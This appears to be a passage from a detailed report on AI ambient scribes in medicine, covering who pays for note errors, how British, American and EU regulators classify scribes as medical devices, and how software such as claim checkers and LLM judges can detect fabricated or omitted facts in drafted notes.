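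Whether the supplier pays anything may depend on its contract with the hospital, which may include an indemnity clause (a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other). NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* recommends clear contracts that set out the supplier's responsibilities and liability, because claims can still reach the NHS organisation. But indemnity clauses are usually confidential, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, so there is little public evidence of what suppliers have agreed to.

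The exact terms of the contract therefore matter. A supplier might promise to cover data breaches but not injuries, or cap its payments at a year's fees. It might also cover injuries only if the clinician reviewed the draft properly. That last condition would exclude almost every claim, because a wrong dose normally reaches a patient only after a clinician has missed it. Before signing, a hospital should ask its lawyers how the contract would apply to a case like the methotrexate one. Doctors who use a personal scribe have probably accepted the supplier's standard terms without legal advice.

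### The recording as evidence

A recording could prove that the rheumatologist said "once a week". Without it, the letter suggests they said "once a day", and a patient who is seriously ill may not remember what was said. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) warns that if a hospital destroys a recording before anyone has properly checked the transcript, doctors may be unable to identify errors. A patient or doctor would also lose evidence they need against the supplier.

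To establish who introduced the mistake, a court would need the original draft and a log of the doctor's edits as well as the recording. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that there are no established standards for such audit trails. If a hospital keeps only the signed note, it may have good evidence against its own doctor but none against the supplier.

Patients have begun to ask for these recordings. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reported in September 2026 on Gail Renee Raphael, an American patient whose attempt to get the recording of a telehealth appointment that March became a legal dispute. Other American lawsuits concern recording without consent, and none of these cases is about an injury from a wrong note. Injury claims often take years, and a settlement may never become public, so the lack of such claims so far is weak evidence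 that the notes are safe.

### Should suppliers pay a share?

There are good reasons to keep liability with the clinician who signs the note. That clinician may be the only person who both knows what happened and sees the draft before it can do harm. Patients benefit from having an obvious person to sue, because they don't have to pay experts to investigate a language model. If suppliers had to share the damages, doctors might check less carefully, and suppliers would raise their prices or refuse to sell to hospitals with difficult patients.

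The main argument for sharing is that a supplier can sometimes prevent the same error for thousands of doctors at once. Whether it has a financial reason to do so depends on its share of the damages. A fix pays for itself if:

*s × H > C*

Here *s* is the supplier's share of the damages, *H* is the damages the fix prevents per year, and *C* is the fix's annual cost.

Suppose an AI scribe used by 2,000 doctors confuses weekly and daily doses often enough to cause one £400,000 claim every two years, or £200,000 a year on average. An automatic check of dose frequencies would prevent these claims and cost the supplier £60,000 a year. Adding the check saves the supplier money only if it pays more than 30% of the damages. The doctors could also prevent the errors by each spending an extra minute a day rereading doses. Over 200 working days, that would take them about 6,700 hours in total, which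 at £60 an hour costs £400,000, more than six times as much as the automatic check.

Suppliers have other reasons to fix errors, especially the fear of losing customers. But hospitals can stop buying a product because of its errors only if they know about them, and some contracts stop researchers from publishing results for named products.

The worry that doctors would check less is probably exaggerated, at least for employed doctors. Their hospital already pays the damages, so they check mostly to protect patients and their own reputation and to avoid trouble with the regulator. Those reasons would remain even if the hospital recovered a third of the money from a supplier. The worry is more serious for doctors who pay for their own insurance, although they would still owe their share of the damages.

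Lawton and colleagues also discuss Smith and Fotheringham's proposal that clinicians and developers pool the risk through insurance. This would avoid long arguments over who was at fault for an error. But if all developers paid the same premium, a careful developer would gain nothing from having fewer errors, so premiums would have to reflect each product's error record.

The best arrangement would let patients keep their simple claim against the doctor or hospital, and make it easier for the hospital to recover part of the compensation from the supplier. Large hospitals could negotiate this in their contracts now, while small practices have less bargaining power and would benefit more from a change in the law. Either way, the terms need some care, because a supplier that had to pay for every omission could protect itself by putting everything the patient said into the note, which would give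 doctors more text to check.

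## When do regulators treat the tool as a medical device?

In Britain, an ambient scribe is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Since 29 July 2026 the regulator has held that drafting notes, letters and discharge summaries for a clinician to check is not a medical purpose. The NHS had told hospitals the opposite the year before. American rules probably treat ordinary notes the same way but are more lenient about suggested diagnoses. The European Union hasn't settled the question.

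### Intended purpose

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product's intended purpose depends on what the manufacturer claims in the instructions, labelling and advertising, including websites and sales presentations. If the manufacturer claims that the product helps to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease, it is a medical device. Software doesn't become a device just because it contains a language model or because doctors use it. The MHRA gives the example of software that only reproduces medical texts, which isn't a device even if a doctor uses it to reach a diagnosis.

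The manufacturer of a medical device has to register with the MHRA, work out the device's risk class and monitor it after sale, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. It also has to report serious incidents, which according to NHS England include events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. Suppose a pharmacist had noticed the daily methotrexate dose in the rheumatologist's letter before the patient took any tablets. If the scribe were a device, the supplier would probably have to report the near miss once it heard about it. The supplier of a scribe that isn't a device has no such duty under device law, although NHS safety standards apply to both kinds of scribe.

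The risk classes, from lowest to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III. An outside organisation has to certify devices in Class IIa and above, while manufacturers of ordinary Class I devices assess their own. Software that provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for one, is usually in Class IIa, and most other software devices are in Class I.

Under the device law that Britain gave up for scribes in July, the only assessment required for a Class I scribe would have been the manufacturer's own. The Next Web nevertheless describes device law as testing scribes for safety and effectiveness before anyone used them.

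### Nine worked examples

The MHRA explains the boundary through nine invented products:

| Example | What the product does | Device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes the consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| 2 | Summarises the consultation for review | No |
| 3 | Sorts what was said into problem lists, medication lists or order sets for the clinician to confirm | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
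| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter from the conversation and the electronic record, for review | No |
| 6 | Summarises the consultation and offers "insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| 7 | Does the same as Example 2, but the manufacturer advertises it as guiding diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| 8 | Saves transcripts to the record without review, then decides which tests are needed and orders them | Yes |
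| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

The boundary is between reorganising information and adding to it. If a doctor says "type 2 diabetes", a scribe can suggest the matching code and stay outside device law. If the doctor mentions only high blood sugar and metformin, and the scribe infers the diagnosis, Example 4 does not cover it.

Example 5 is the broadest, because it covers summaries that draw on the whole electronic record. A model that picks 20 facts from a three-week stay adds no new information, but the next doctor's decisions depend on which 20 it picks. The guidance covers only products that use ambient voice technology, so it doesn't apply to the discharge tool at Chelsea and Westminster, which NHS England classed as a Class I device. But a tool like that would not be a device by the reasoning of Example 5.

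A fabrication doesn't change a scribe's status either, because in the MHRA's view unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new purpose. A scribe that records an aspirin allergy the patient doesn't have is still an administrative product, even though the error could change the patient's treatment. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to design their products to limit such errors, but it has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device, as the law firm Bristows points out in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. Bristows suggests the expectation might still matter, because the MHRA could treat software that doesn't do enough to limit errors as carrying an implied medical claim, or the supplier could fall short of the NHS's own safety standard and lose the right to sell to hospitals.

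### The same software with a different advertisement

The software in Examples 2 and 7 is identical, but the manufacturer in Example 7 claims that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Under the MHRA's classification rules, a claim to support clinicians in diagnostic tasks can also put a device in Class IIa. Adding or removing one sentence on a website could therefore determine whether a scribe needs outside certification or is not regulated as a device at all.

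This rule makes some sense, because a doctor who has read that a scribe guides diagnosis may rely on it more, which adds to the risk. But suppliers also benefit from advertising modestly, whether or not their software is accurate. The Next Web points out that a supplier can avoid a regulatory process by marketing its scribe as a passive transcriber.

According to the MHRA, a manufacturer can't avoid medical device regulation with a general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. The product in Example 6 is a medical device even though its manufacturer warns users that the insights don't replace traditional diagnosis.

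Australian experience suggests this loophole is a real problem. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that the country's device regulator examined 12 scribes and found medical device functions in eight. None of the suppliers had registered their software as a device, and they relied on standard disclaimers instead.

NHS England warns that a doctor may be able to instruct a scribe, perhaps unintentionally, to produce something beyond its intended purpose. For instance, a doctor could ask a note-writing scribe what else might explain a patient's chest pain. That question alone wouldn't make the scribe a medical device, but it would be one if the supplier presented answering such questions as a feature.

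### How much depends on the clinician's review

In all five examples that fall outside device law, a clinician reviews the output. The MHRA considers whether the manufacturer intends this review to happen, not how well clinicians do it. A scribe therefore has the same status whether its users check every line or sign every draft unread. But the experiments on checking showed that clinicians often miss errors in the drafts they review.

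The MHRA calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and wants manufacturers to reduce risk through design first. An instruction to check every draft is close to a warning, so this reliance on review looks weak by the MHRA's own principles.

It is less clear whether a scribe counts as a medical device if it saves its notes without review but does nothing else. Example 8 combines unreviewed saving with ordering tests, so it doesn't show whether saving alone would be enough. Bristows thinks it probably would, because a product is hard to describe as merely helping with paperwork when no human checks its output. That is sensible as policy but doesn't follow easily from the legal test, since a transcript has the same purpose whether or not anyone reads it before the software files it. The MHRA should settle this with another example, because automatic filing is an obvious next step for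 suppliers that want to save doctors more time.

### How the NHS position changed

In 2025 the official position was nearly the opposite. In February, the MHRA published guidance on digital mental health technology. According to Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, software counted as a medical device under this guidance if it summarised consultations and the summaries went into the patient's record. NHS England took the same position in its April guidance on scribes. Bristows writes that NHS England in effect considered all scribes to be devices.

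In a letter of 9 June 2025, NHS England told staff to stop using unregistered AI scribes immediately, according to a BMJ report quoted on the health information forum HIFA (2025). Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) reports that the British Medical Association advised GPs to pause their use of scribes until they had done data protection and safety checks, and to look for Class I registration.

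Few suppliers seem to have met this standard. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products on offer to British clinicians in early November 2025, identified 118 scribes. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, and the reviewers could confirm only six of those on the MHRA's register. Some suppliers may have registered without advertising it, but the old rule clearly protected patients less in practice than its wording implied.

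NHS England then opened its register of suppliers, at first only to scribes with Class I status. Despite this limit, David Strain and Mark Coley of the BMA, the doctors' union, call the rollout "impulsive" in The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes* and object that the 19 listed products had not been shown to be accurate in a busy clinic.

A hospital that asked whether its note-writing scribe was a device would have got a different answer in August 2026 than in August 2025, although Parliament didn't change the law. The MHRA revised its mental health guidance to match the July 2026 guidance on the day the latter was published, and NHS England deleted its own explanation of device law. The law firm Mills & Reeve nevertheless considers the July guidance a clarification and not a change of approach by the MHRA (Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026)).

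### What hospital boards now have to check

The heads of the MHRA and of NHS England's digital services explained the change in a joint letter to hospital leaders, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). It makes hospitals responsible for safe deployment whatever a product's status, and asks boards to assure themselves, among other things, that:

- users review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for care
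- the hospital understands what each product is for, and reviews any new function that could turn it into a device
- staff know that the output may be inaccurate
- the hospital monitors risks, including automation bias, and has clear arrangements for reporting incidents
- contracts give the hospital the right to audit the supplier and to deal with changes, including updates to the AI model.

The points about new functions and contracts are probably the most useful, because a supplier could add an "insights" button in a routine update, and if the hospital didn't notice, its doctors might end up using an uncertified device. The letter is much vaguer about review. It sets no minimum time for checking and no maximum error rate, and it doesn't explain how a board could find out whether doctors read their drafts.

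NHS England also hopes that scribes will free up time for extra outpatient appointments. If appointments took up all the time saved, clinicians would have less time for the review that the product's exemption from device law depends on.

### Clarity, or a transfer of risk?

Supporters of the guidance make two main arguments. The first is that uncertainty was delaying a useful technology. The government had already given this reason in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, says in Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* that the guidance will "unlock faster uptake of lower risk tools", while products that support diagnosis or treatment remain regulated. Clear examples help because a small supplier can now compare its product with nine cases instead of paying a lawyer to interpret two inconsistent documents.

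The other argument, made by techUK, which represents technology companies, is that regulation should be proportionate. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) says that most scribes are administrative tools, that treating them as devices was always a cautious interim position, and that a scribe shouldn't face the same requirements as an algorithm that reads medical images. But the old rule already set different requirements, since a Class I scribe needed no outside certification, whereas software that diagnoses from images generally would. techUK makes a stronger point when it says that hospitals may still make device status a condition of purchase.

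The Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes do much more than transcribe, because they also select what is important enough to include. It calls them "inference machines" and argues that a summary which informs diagnosis or treatment is decision support "in all but name". It also fears that responsibility for inaccurate notes will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. They worry, for example, that some scribes discard audio classed as unimportant before transcribing the rest, and a doctor who reads the draft can't tell what was lost.

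The college is right about what the software does, and the error audits support it. A scribe that leaves out the working diagnosis affects the next doctor's decisions as surely as one that suggests a diagnosis. The college's argument about responsibility needs a qualification. Registration wouldn't have made suppliers pay for injuries, but it would have given them a legal duty to look for harm and report it. That duty is the main thing patients lost in July, and it matters because the supplier may be the only party that hears about the same error from many hospitals.

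The college is less convincing when it warns that the decision will leave hospitals with tools that can't work together. The joint letter tells hospitals to buy scribes that connect to the electronic record, whether or not those scribes are medical devices.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep note-writing scribes out of the higher device classes but require every supplier to report serious errors. This would put little burden on careful suppliers and would apply regardless of how they advertise their products.

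### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its current guidance on decision support, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), does not mention scribes, so its effect on them has to be inferred. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. Older FDA slides list administrative support and electronic patient records among them. An ordinary scribe that drafts notes for review probably fits within these exclusions.

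Software that supports clinical decisions also stays outside device law if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional without replacing their judgement.
4. The professional can check the basis for its advice, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

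The FDA names discharge papers among the summaries that can meet the third condition. It also accepts lists of possible diagnoses, tests or treatments, so a scribe's "insights" could stay outside device law in the US but not in the UK. Software that recommends a single option would fail the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device law if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

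The fourth condition is hard for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, identify the sources behind a recommendation, and point out missing information about the patient. A scribe that just listed three diagnoses under the note would probably not meet the condition.

The FDA also considers whether the professional has time to check the software's output. In its view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because urgency makes automation bias worse. The MHRA's examples don't include a similar time requirement for checking drafts. If regulators applied the FDA's reasoning to paperwork, they would have to ask whether a doctor can properly review the summary of a three-week stay in five minutes.

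The FDA treats software that gives recommendations directly to patients as a device. A drafted portal reply is advice to the clinician as long as the clinician decides whether to send it. If the software sent medical advice to the patient on its own, it would probably become a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. At a public meeting that March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff stressed that the four conditions had not changed.

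### The European Union

The EU also decides device status by intended purpose, but it has issued no definitive guidance on scribes. Bristows mentions longstanding rumours that an EU committee on borderline products is considering an example after a referral from Norway's regulator. EU device law still applies in Northern Ireland, so a scribe's status there is uncertain even if it is clearly not a device in England.

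Whether the tool counts as a medical device matters more in the EU than in Britain. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. If the EU decided that an AI scribe's summary was such information, suppliers would need outside certification, not just the registration that Britain used to expect.

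Certification would also trigger the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. A scribe that isn't a device would not become high-risk by this route.

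### When scribes begin to place orders

The joint letter predicts that scribes will go on to order medicines and diagnostic tests. Whether this makes them devices depends on who chooses the order and who confirms it. Because the FDA hasn't ruled on scribes, the American column applies its general criteria:

| What the scribe does | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in an order that the doctor spoke aloud, for the doctor to confirm | Not a device | Probably not a device |
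| Suggests tests nobody mentioned, for the doctor to choose from | Device | Probably not a device if the doctor can check the reasons and the decision isn't urgent |
| Chooses and places the order without asking | Device | Probably a device |

The first row deserves the most attention because British device law doesn't apply to it, yet a mistake there could harm a patient within hours. One scribe in Fox and colleagues' audit turned a choice between two antibiotics into prescriptions for both. If that error appeared in a note, a pharmacist or the next doctor might question it. If the scribe had also filled in the order form, the doctor could have ordered both drugs with a single click. Example 3 would still cover the product, because the scribe only arranges what was said and a clinician confirms the result.

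Hospitals can reduce this danger without waiting for a change in the law. They could require the doctor to confirm each medicine and dose separately from the note, and keep the electronic record's usual allergy and interaction warnings switched on for orders that come from a scribe.

Future rules may not help with this either. In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged approval for new AI models, continuous monitoring, a public search tool for safety information and stronger powers for the regulator, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government has yet to respond. The commission proposed the monitoring and the search tool for AI-enabled medical devices, so neither would cover a scribe that fills in prescriptions for a doctor to confirm unless the government extended them to other products.

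## How much of the checking can software do?

Software can find many of the false statements in a draft but far fewer of the missing facts. The best tools for checking single statements agree with clinicians more than 90% of the time. The best published methods for detecting omissions find between a quarter and just over a third of them, unless the hospital accepts many false alarms.

### Source links

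Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *LCDS*, describe a Chinese system that adds source links to discharge summaries:

1. The software splits the draft and the record into sentences and numbers each sentence of the record.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o takes each draft sentence and returns only the numbers of the record sentences that support it.
3. When the doctor clicks on a draft sentence, the software highlights those record sentences.

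Because the model returns only numbers, it can't invent a quotation. But it can pick a sentence that is on the right subject and doesn't support the claim. For example, it might cite a plan to stop a medicine as evidence that the patient has stopped it. The doctor will notice the error only by clicking through and reading the sentence.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical questions, splits the checking into three tests: whether each claim has a quotation, whether the quotation appears word for word in the source, and whether it is enough on its own to support the claim. A text search can do the second test, but the third takes judgement, and the researchers left it to an LLM.

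There is little direct evidence that links make reviewers faster or more accurate. Yuan and colleagues scored the quality of their summaries but didn't time anyone checking them. The closest test is in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients, sometimes with the record alone and sometimes with an AI summary that listed its source notes at the bottom. They took 9.45 minutes per patient and got 86.7% of the answers right with the summary, compared with 10.30 minutes and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

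The physicians valued the references, though one suggestion was to show them on hover to avoid scrolling to the bottom each time. But the comparison group had no summary, so the study doesn't show the effect of the reference links separately from that of the summary. When the physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, so they probably didn't open the source notes often.

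NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. This is sensible even without better evidence, because a doctor who doubts a sentence can check it in seconds. However, the links don't show what a summary leaves out.

### Testing each claim

Fact-checking software also gives a verdict on each statement. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a checker from Stanford that works in four steps:

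1. A language model splits the draft into sentences, or into smaller claims that each contain one fact.
2. It splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the pieces in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant pieces, up to 50 of them.
4. The model compares the claim with those pieces, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

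One AI-written summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed the intubation was for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". It labelled the claim that the patient had vomited "not addressed" because the retrieved notes didn't mention vomiting.

The test data came from 100 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The final set has 13,070 statements, taken from summaries written by doctors and by Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label counted as correct. Fox and colleagues report that, in the version published in the journal *NEJM AI*, the best configuration agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries.

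HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) compares this figure with the 88.5% agreement between clinicians, which makes the software look better than a doctor. The comparison is unfair because the software was scored against a majority vote, in which individual mistakes partly cancel out, while the clinicians were scored against each other. A fairer comparison estimates each clinician's accuracy from the preprint's figures. Clinicians agreed on 84.7% of whole sentences, so if they make mistakes independently, each is right about 92% of the time (0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.85). The software scored 92.7%. On single-fact claims, the same reasoning puts each clinician at about 94%, and the software scored 88.8%. The software is therefore roughly as good as one clinician, and perhaps a little worse on single facts.

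That is still useful, because clinicians can't check every draft by hand. In the preprint, they spent 1,618 hours giving three labels to each of 13,290 statements, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, checking a summary with 30 claims would take more than an hour.

The overall score doesn't show how well the software catches errors, because most statements in an AI-written summary are true and a checker that approved everything would also score well. When at least one clinician had marked a statement as unsupported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time, so the correct answer is doubtful for the statements that matter most. The software can also produce nonsense when it splits sentences. For example, it took a sentence listing several tests and findings and extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eye.

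VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it approves a claim that repeats an old mistake. It does worse on summaries written by doctors, which contain things they learned at the bedside. Agreement on these summaries was about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. A hospital should run such a checker before the doctor edits the draft, because afterwards the checker will flag what the doctor added from memory.

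### A worked example

Chung and colleagues state that VeriFact does not address omissions. It checks the statements in the draft, so it has nothing to check when a fact is left out. To find omissions, software has to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the draft.

Suppose a woman phones her GP about a cough. She has had it for six days, takes 5 mg of ramipril a day for her blood pressure, and once had a rash and swollen lips after taking penicillin. The GP prescribes doxycycline, 200 mg today and then 100 mg a day for four days. The scribe's draft gives the ramipril dose as 10 mg, leaves out the reaction to penicillin, and adds that her lungs were clear on examination.

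| Transcript | Draft | Claim checking | Fact listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough for six days | Cough for six days | Supported | Present |
| Ramipril 5 mg a day | Ramipril 10 mg a day | Not supported | Present, but with the wrong dose |
| No examination | Lungs clear on examination | Not supported | Nothing to look for |
| Rash and swollen lips after penicillin | Nothing | Nothing to test | Absent |
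| Doxycycline, 200 mg then 100 mg | Doxycycline, 200 mg then 100 mg | Supported | Present |

A hospital needs both claim checking and fact listing to catch all three errors, because only claim checking finds the invented examination and only fact listing finds the missing allergy. Both can find the wrong dose, although fact listing would miss it if the software searched only for the word "ramipril".

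### Asking a model what is missing

A simpler method is to give an LLM judge the transcript and the note and ask it for any problems. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini that graded a summary in 22 seconds. Physicians took about ten minutes, and the judge's scores agreed well with theirs.

This simple approach hardly works for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the three-scribe audit, tested it on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had one complete note and one with a single planted error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The researchers had to repair clinicians' published notes before using them as the complete versions, because all 98 they checked differed from the matching transcripts in some way that mattered.

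The researchers tried eight versions of a judge built on an OpenAI model. The versions differed in whether the judge also had to look for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. One measure was how often the judge scored the faulty note below the complete version of the same note, where guessing gives 0.50. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 when facts had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when facts had been left out.

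A hospital has no complete version of a draft note to compare it with, so it needs a judge that can detect omissions from the draft alone. The best scoring version flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, which is barely better than chance. Some yes-or-no versions flagged about 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Neither better wording nor automatic rewriting of the instructions produced a usable judge.

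Fact listing worked better. The researchers built it as a series of separate steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by how much harm their absence could do.
3. A third model decides for each fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
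4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

A single prompt can also have one model do both the listing and the checking. This costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the separate steps, but it returns only a score, while the separate steps identify the missing fact.

Most of the gain came from asking a yes-or-no question about each fact. When the researchers gave the ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict for each fact, it reached 0.79. Extra reasoning time alone raised the ordinary judge's result to 0.67. An overall score works badly because one missing fact among 38, even a penicillin allergy, barely changes an average.

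The researchers then ran the methods on 261 real notes from the three-scribe audit, 87 of which had a confirmed omission:

| Method | Planted omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Other real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, best version | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact listing in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
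| Fact listing in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| The same prompt, stricter threshold | not used | not used | 32.2% | 5.2% |

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 drafts and 150 have an omission, close to the rate in the audit. At its original threshold, the single prompt would flag 128 of the drafts with an omission and 376 of the 850 without one, so doctors would have to recheck half of all drafts. At the stricter threshold, it would flag 48 drafts with an omission and 44 without, and miss the other 102 omissions. These false alarm counts are probably overstated, because the audit was strict about what counted as an omission and cleared many notes that a doctor would still want to correct.

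The researchers have the same commercial interest as in the audit, and a physician on their team did most of the human checking. But their finding that most judges miss omissions is unlikely to serve that interest.

Software can also miss a fact that was left out of one section of a note but appears in another. Suppose the draft about the cough had an empty allergy section, but its plan mentioned "doxycycline because of penicillin allergy". Fact listing would find the allergy and pass the note, but a prescriber who looked only at the allergy section would miss it. In 57 of the test notes, the missing fact was still stated in full elsewhere, usually under another heading. The separate steps flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Software that checks the allergy section as well as the whole note might catch more of them.

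Clinicians can also write the list of facts, as in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, where they name the key facts of a case and several language models vote on whether the summary includes them. The models' verdicts agreed very closely with those of seven physicians (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is a good way to test a tool on a fixed set of cases, but hospitals could not pay someone to write a list for every draft.

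### Leaving gaps visible

Some errors start when the source is unclear and the model guesses, as when a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy from an inaudible answer. The remedy is to let the software mark information as missing or unclear. An allergy field needs at least three possible values: a named allergy, "none, confirmed with the patient", and "not established". An empty field is dangerous because one reader will think the patient has no allergies and another will think nobody asked.

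This works only if the model can detect that it is guessing. It can mark an inaudible answer as unknown, but if the speech recogniser replaces a word with another that makes sense, the transcript gives no sign of the error. VeriFact also did not reliably distinguish missing information from contradictions, and tended to apply the label "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". A doctor needs to know which it is, because a contradiction has to be corrected, while missing information may mean asking the patient.

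Too many flags would also use up the time a scribe saves. If it saves about a minute per note and each unknown takes ten seconds to resolve, six unknowns cancel the saving. Designers should therefore reserve compulsory fields for facts whose absence could do serious harm, such as allergies, doses of high-risk medicines and who will follow up a test.

### Highlighting only the dangerous items

The same trade-off applies to highlighting. In the omission study, the software at first flagged a note only when a critical fact was missing. When the researchers extended this to facts of medium importance, the share of notes with an omission that it flagged rose from 24.6% to 59.0%. But the share of complete notes it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 35.7%, because good notes leave out many facts of medium importance.

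Somebody has to decide which facts count as critical, and opinions differ. Two models that graded the same facts without written rules agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With written rules, a different pair of models reached 0.66. The physician on the team regraded ten facts that had triggered a flag and at first called only one of them critical, though all ten were clinically important. A hospital should therefore have its own clinicians list the high-risk items before it turns on highlighting.

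*CARE*, a system from Stanford and Google DeepMind researchers, lets a hospital choose what share of errors may go unhighlighted, such as 15% of a document's omissions on average. The software uses local examples to set thresholds that meet this target, then highlights doubtful sentences in the draft and source sentences that the draft appears to omit. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge, it found about 90% of the omissions that a stronger model had identified.

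The reading time depends heavily on the length of the source. For consultations, the software highlighted an average of 15 transcript sentences. For discharge summaries, it highlighted 236 sentences, two-thirds of the source. Clinicians reading without the software took 8.4 seconds per sentence. At that rate, the highlighted sentences would take about two minutes to read for a consultation and 33 minutes for a hospital stay. This much highlighting is therefore just about practical for a long visit note, but for a discharge summary it saves little compared with reading the whole record.

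Clinicians also don't act on everything the software highlights. In a small study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software caught rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. The share that clinicians marked rose only to 60.3%, and this gain could be due to chance. They apparently left nearly a fifth of all omissions unmarked even though the software had pointed them out.

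### When writer and judge share a blind spot

An LLM judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, warns that judges may share failures with the models they grade and may prefer text from related models.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a judge normally catches 80% of them. If their mistakes are independent, 20 remain. If 30 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, it catches none of those and 56 of the other 70, so 44 remain. A test with planted errors wouldn't reveal this, because the people who plant them don't choose the mistakes that the model tends to make.

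A model can sometimes catch most of its own errors. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a Mayo Clinic assistant that answered patients' questions about surgery between March and August 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the answers and judged them, with approved medical guidance to refer to. The judge put 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges in the same category as the physicians did. But it passed as correct 35 of the 357 answers that the physicians considered wrong, or about one in ten. The study didn't compare it with a judge from another company, so we can't tell how many of the 35 were missed because the model had the same blind spot in both roles.

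Using a judge model from another company is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't solve the problem of missed omissions. When the researchers in the omission study repeated two of their tests with a Gemini model as the judge, it scored about 0.95 on added or altered facts, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

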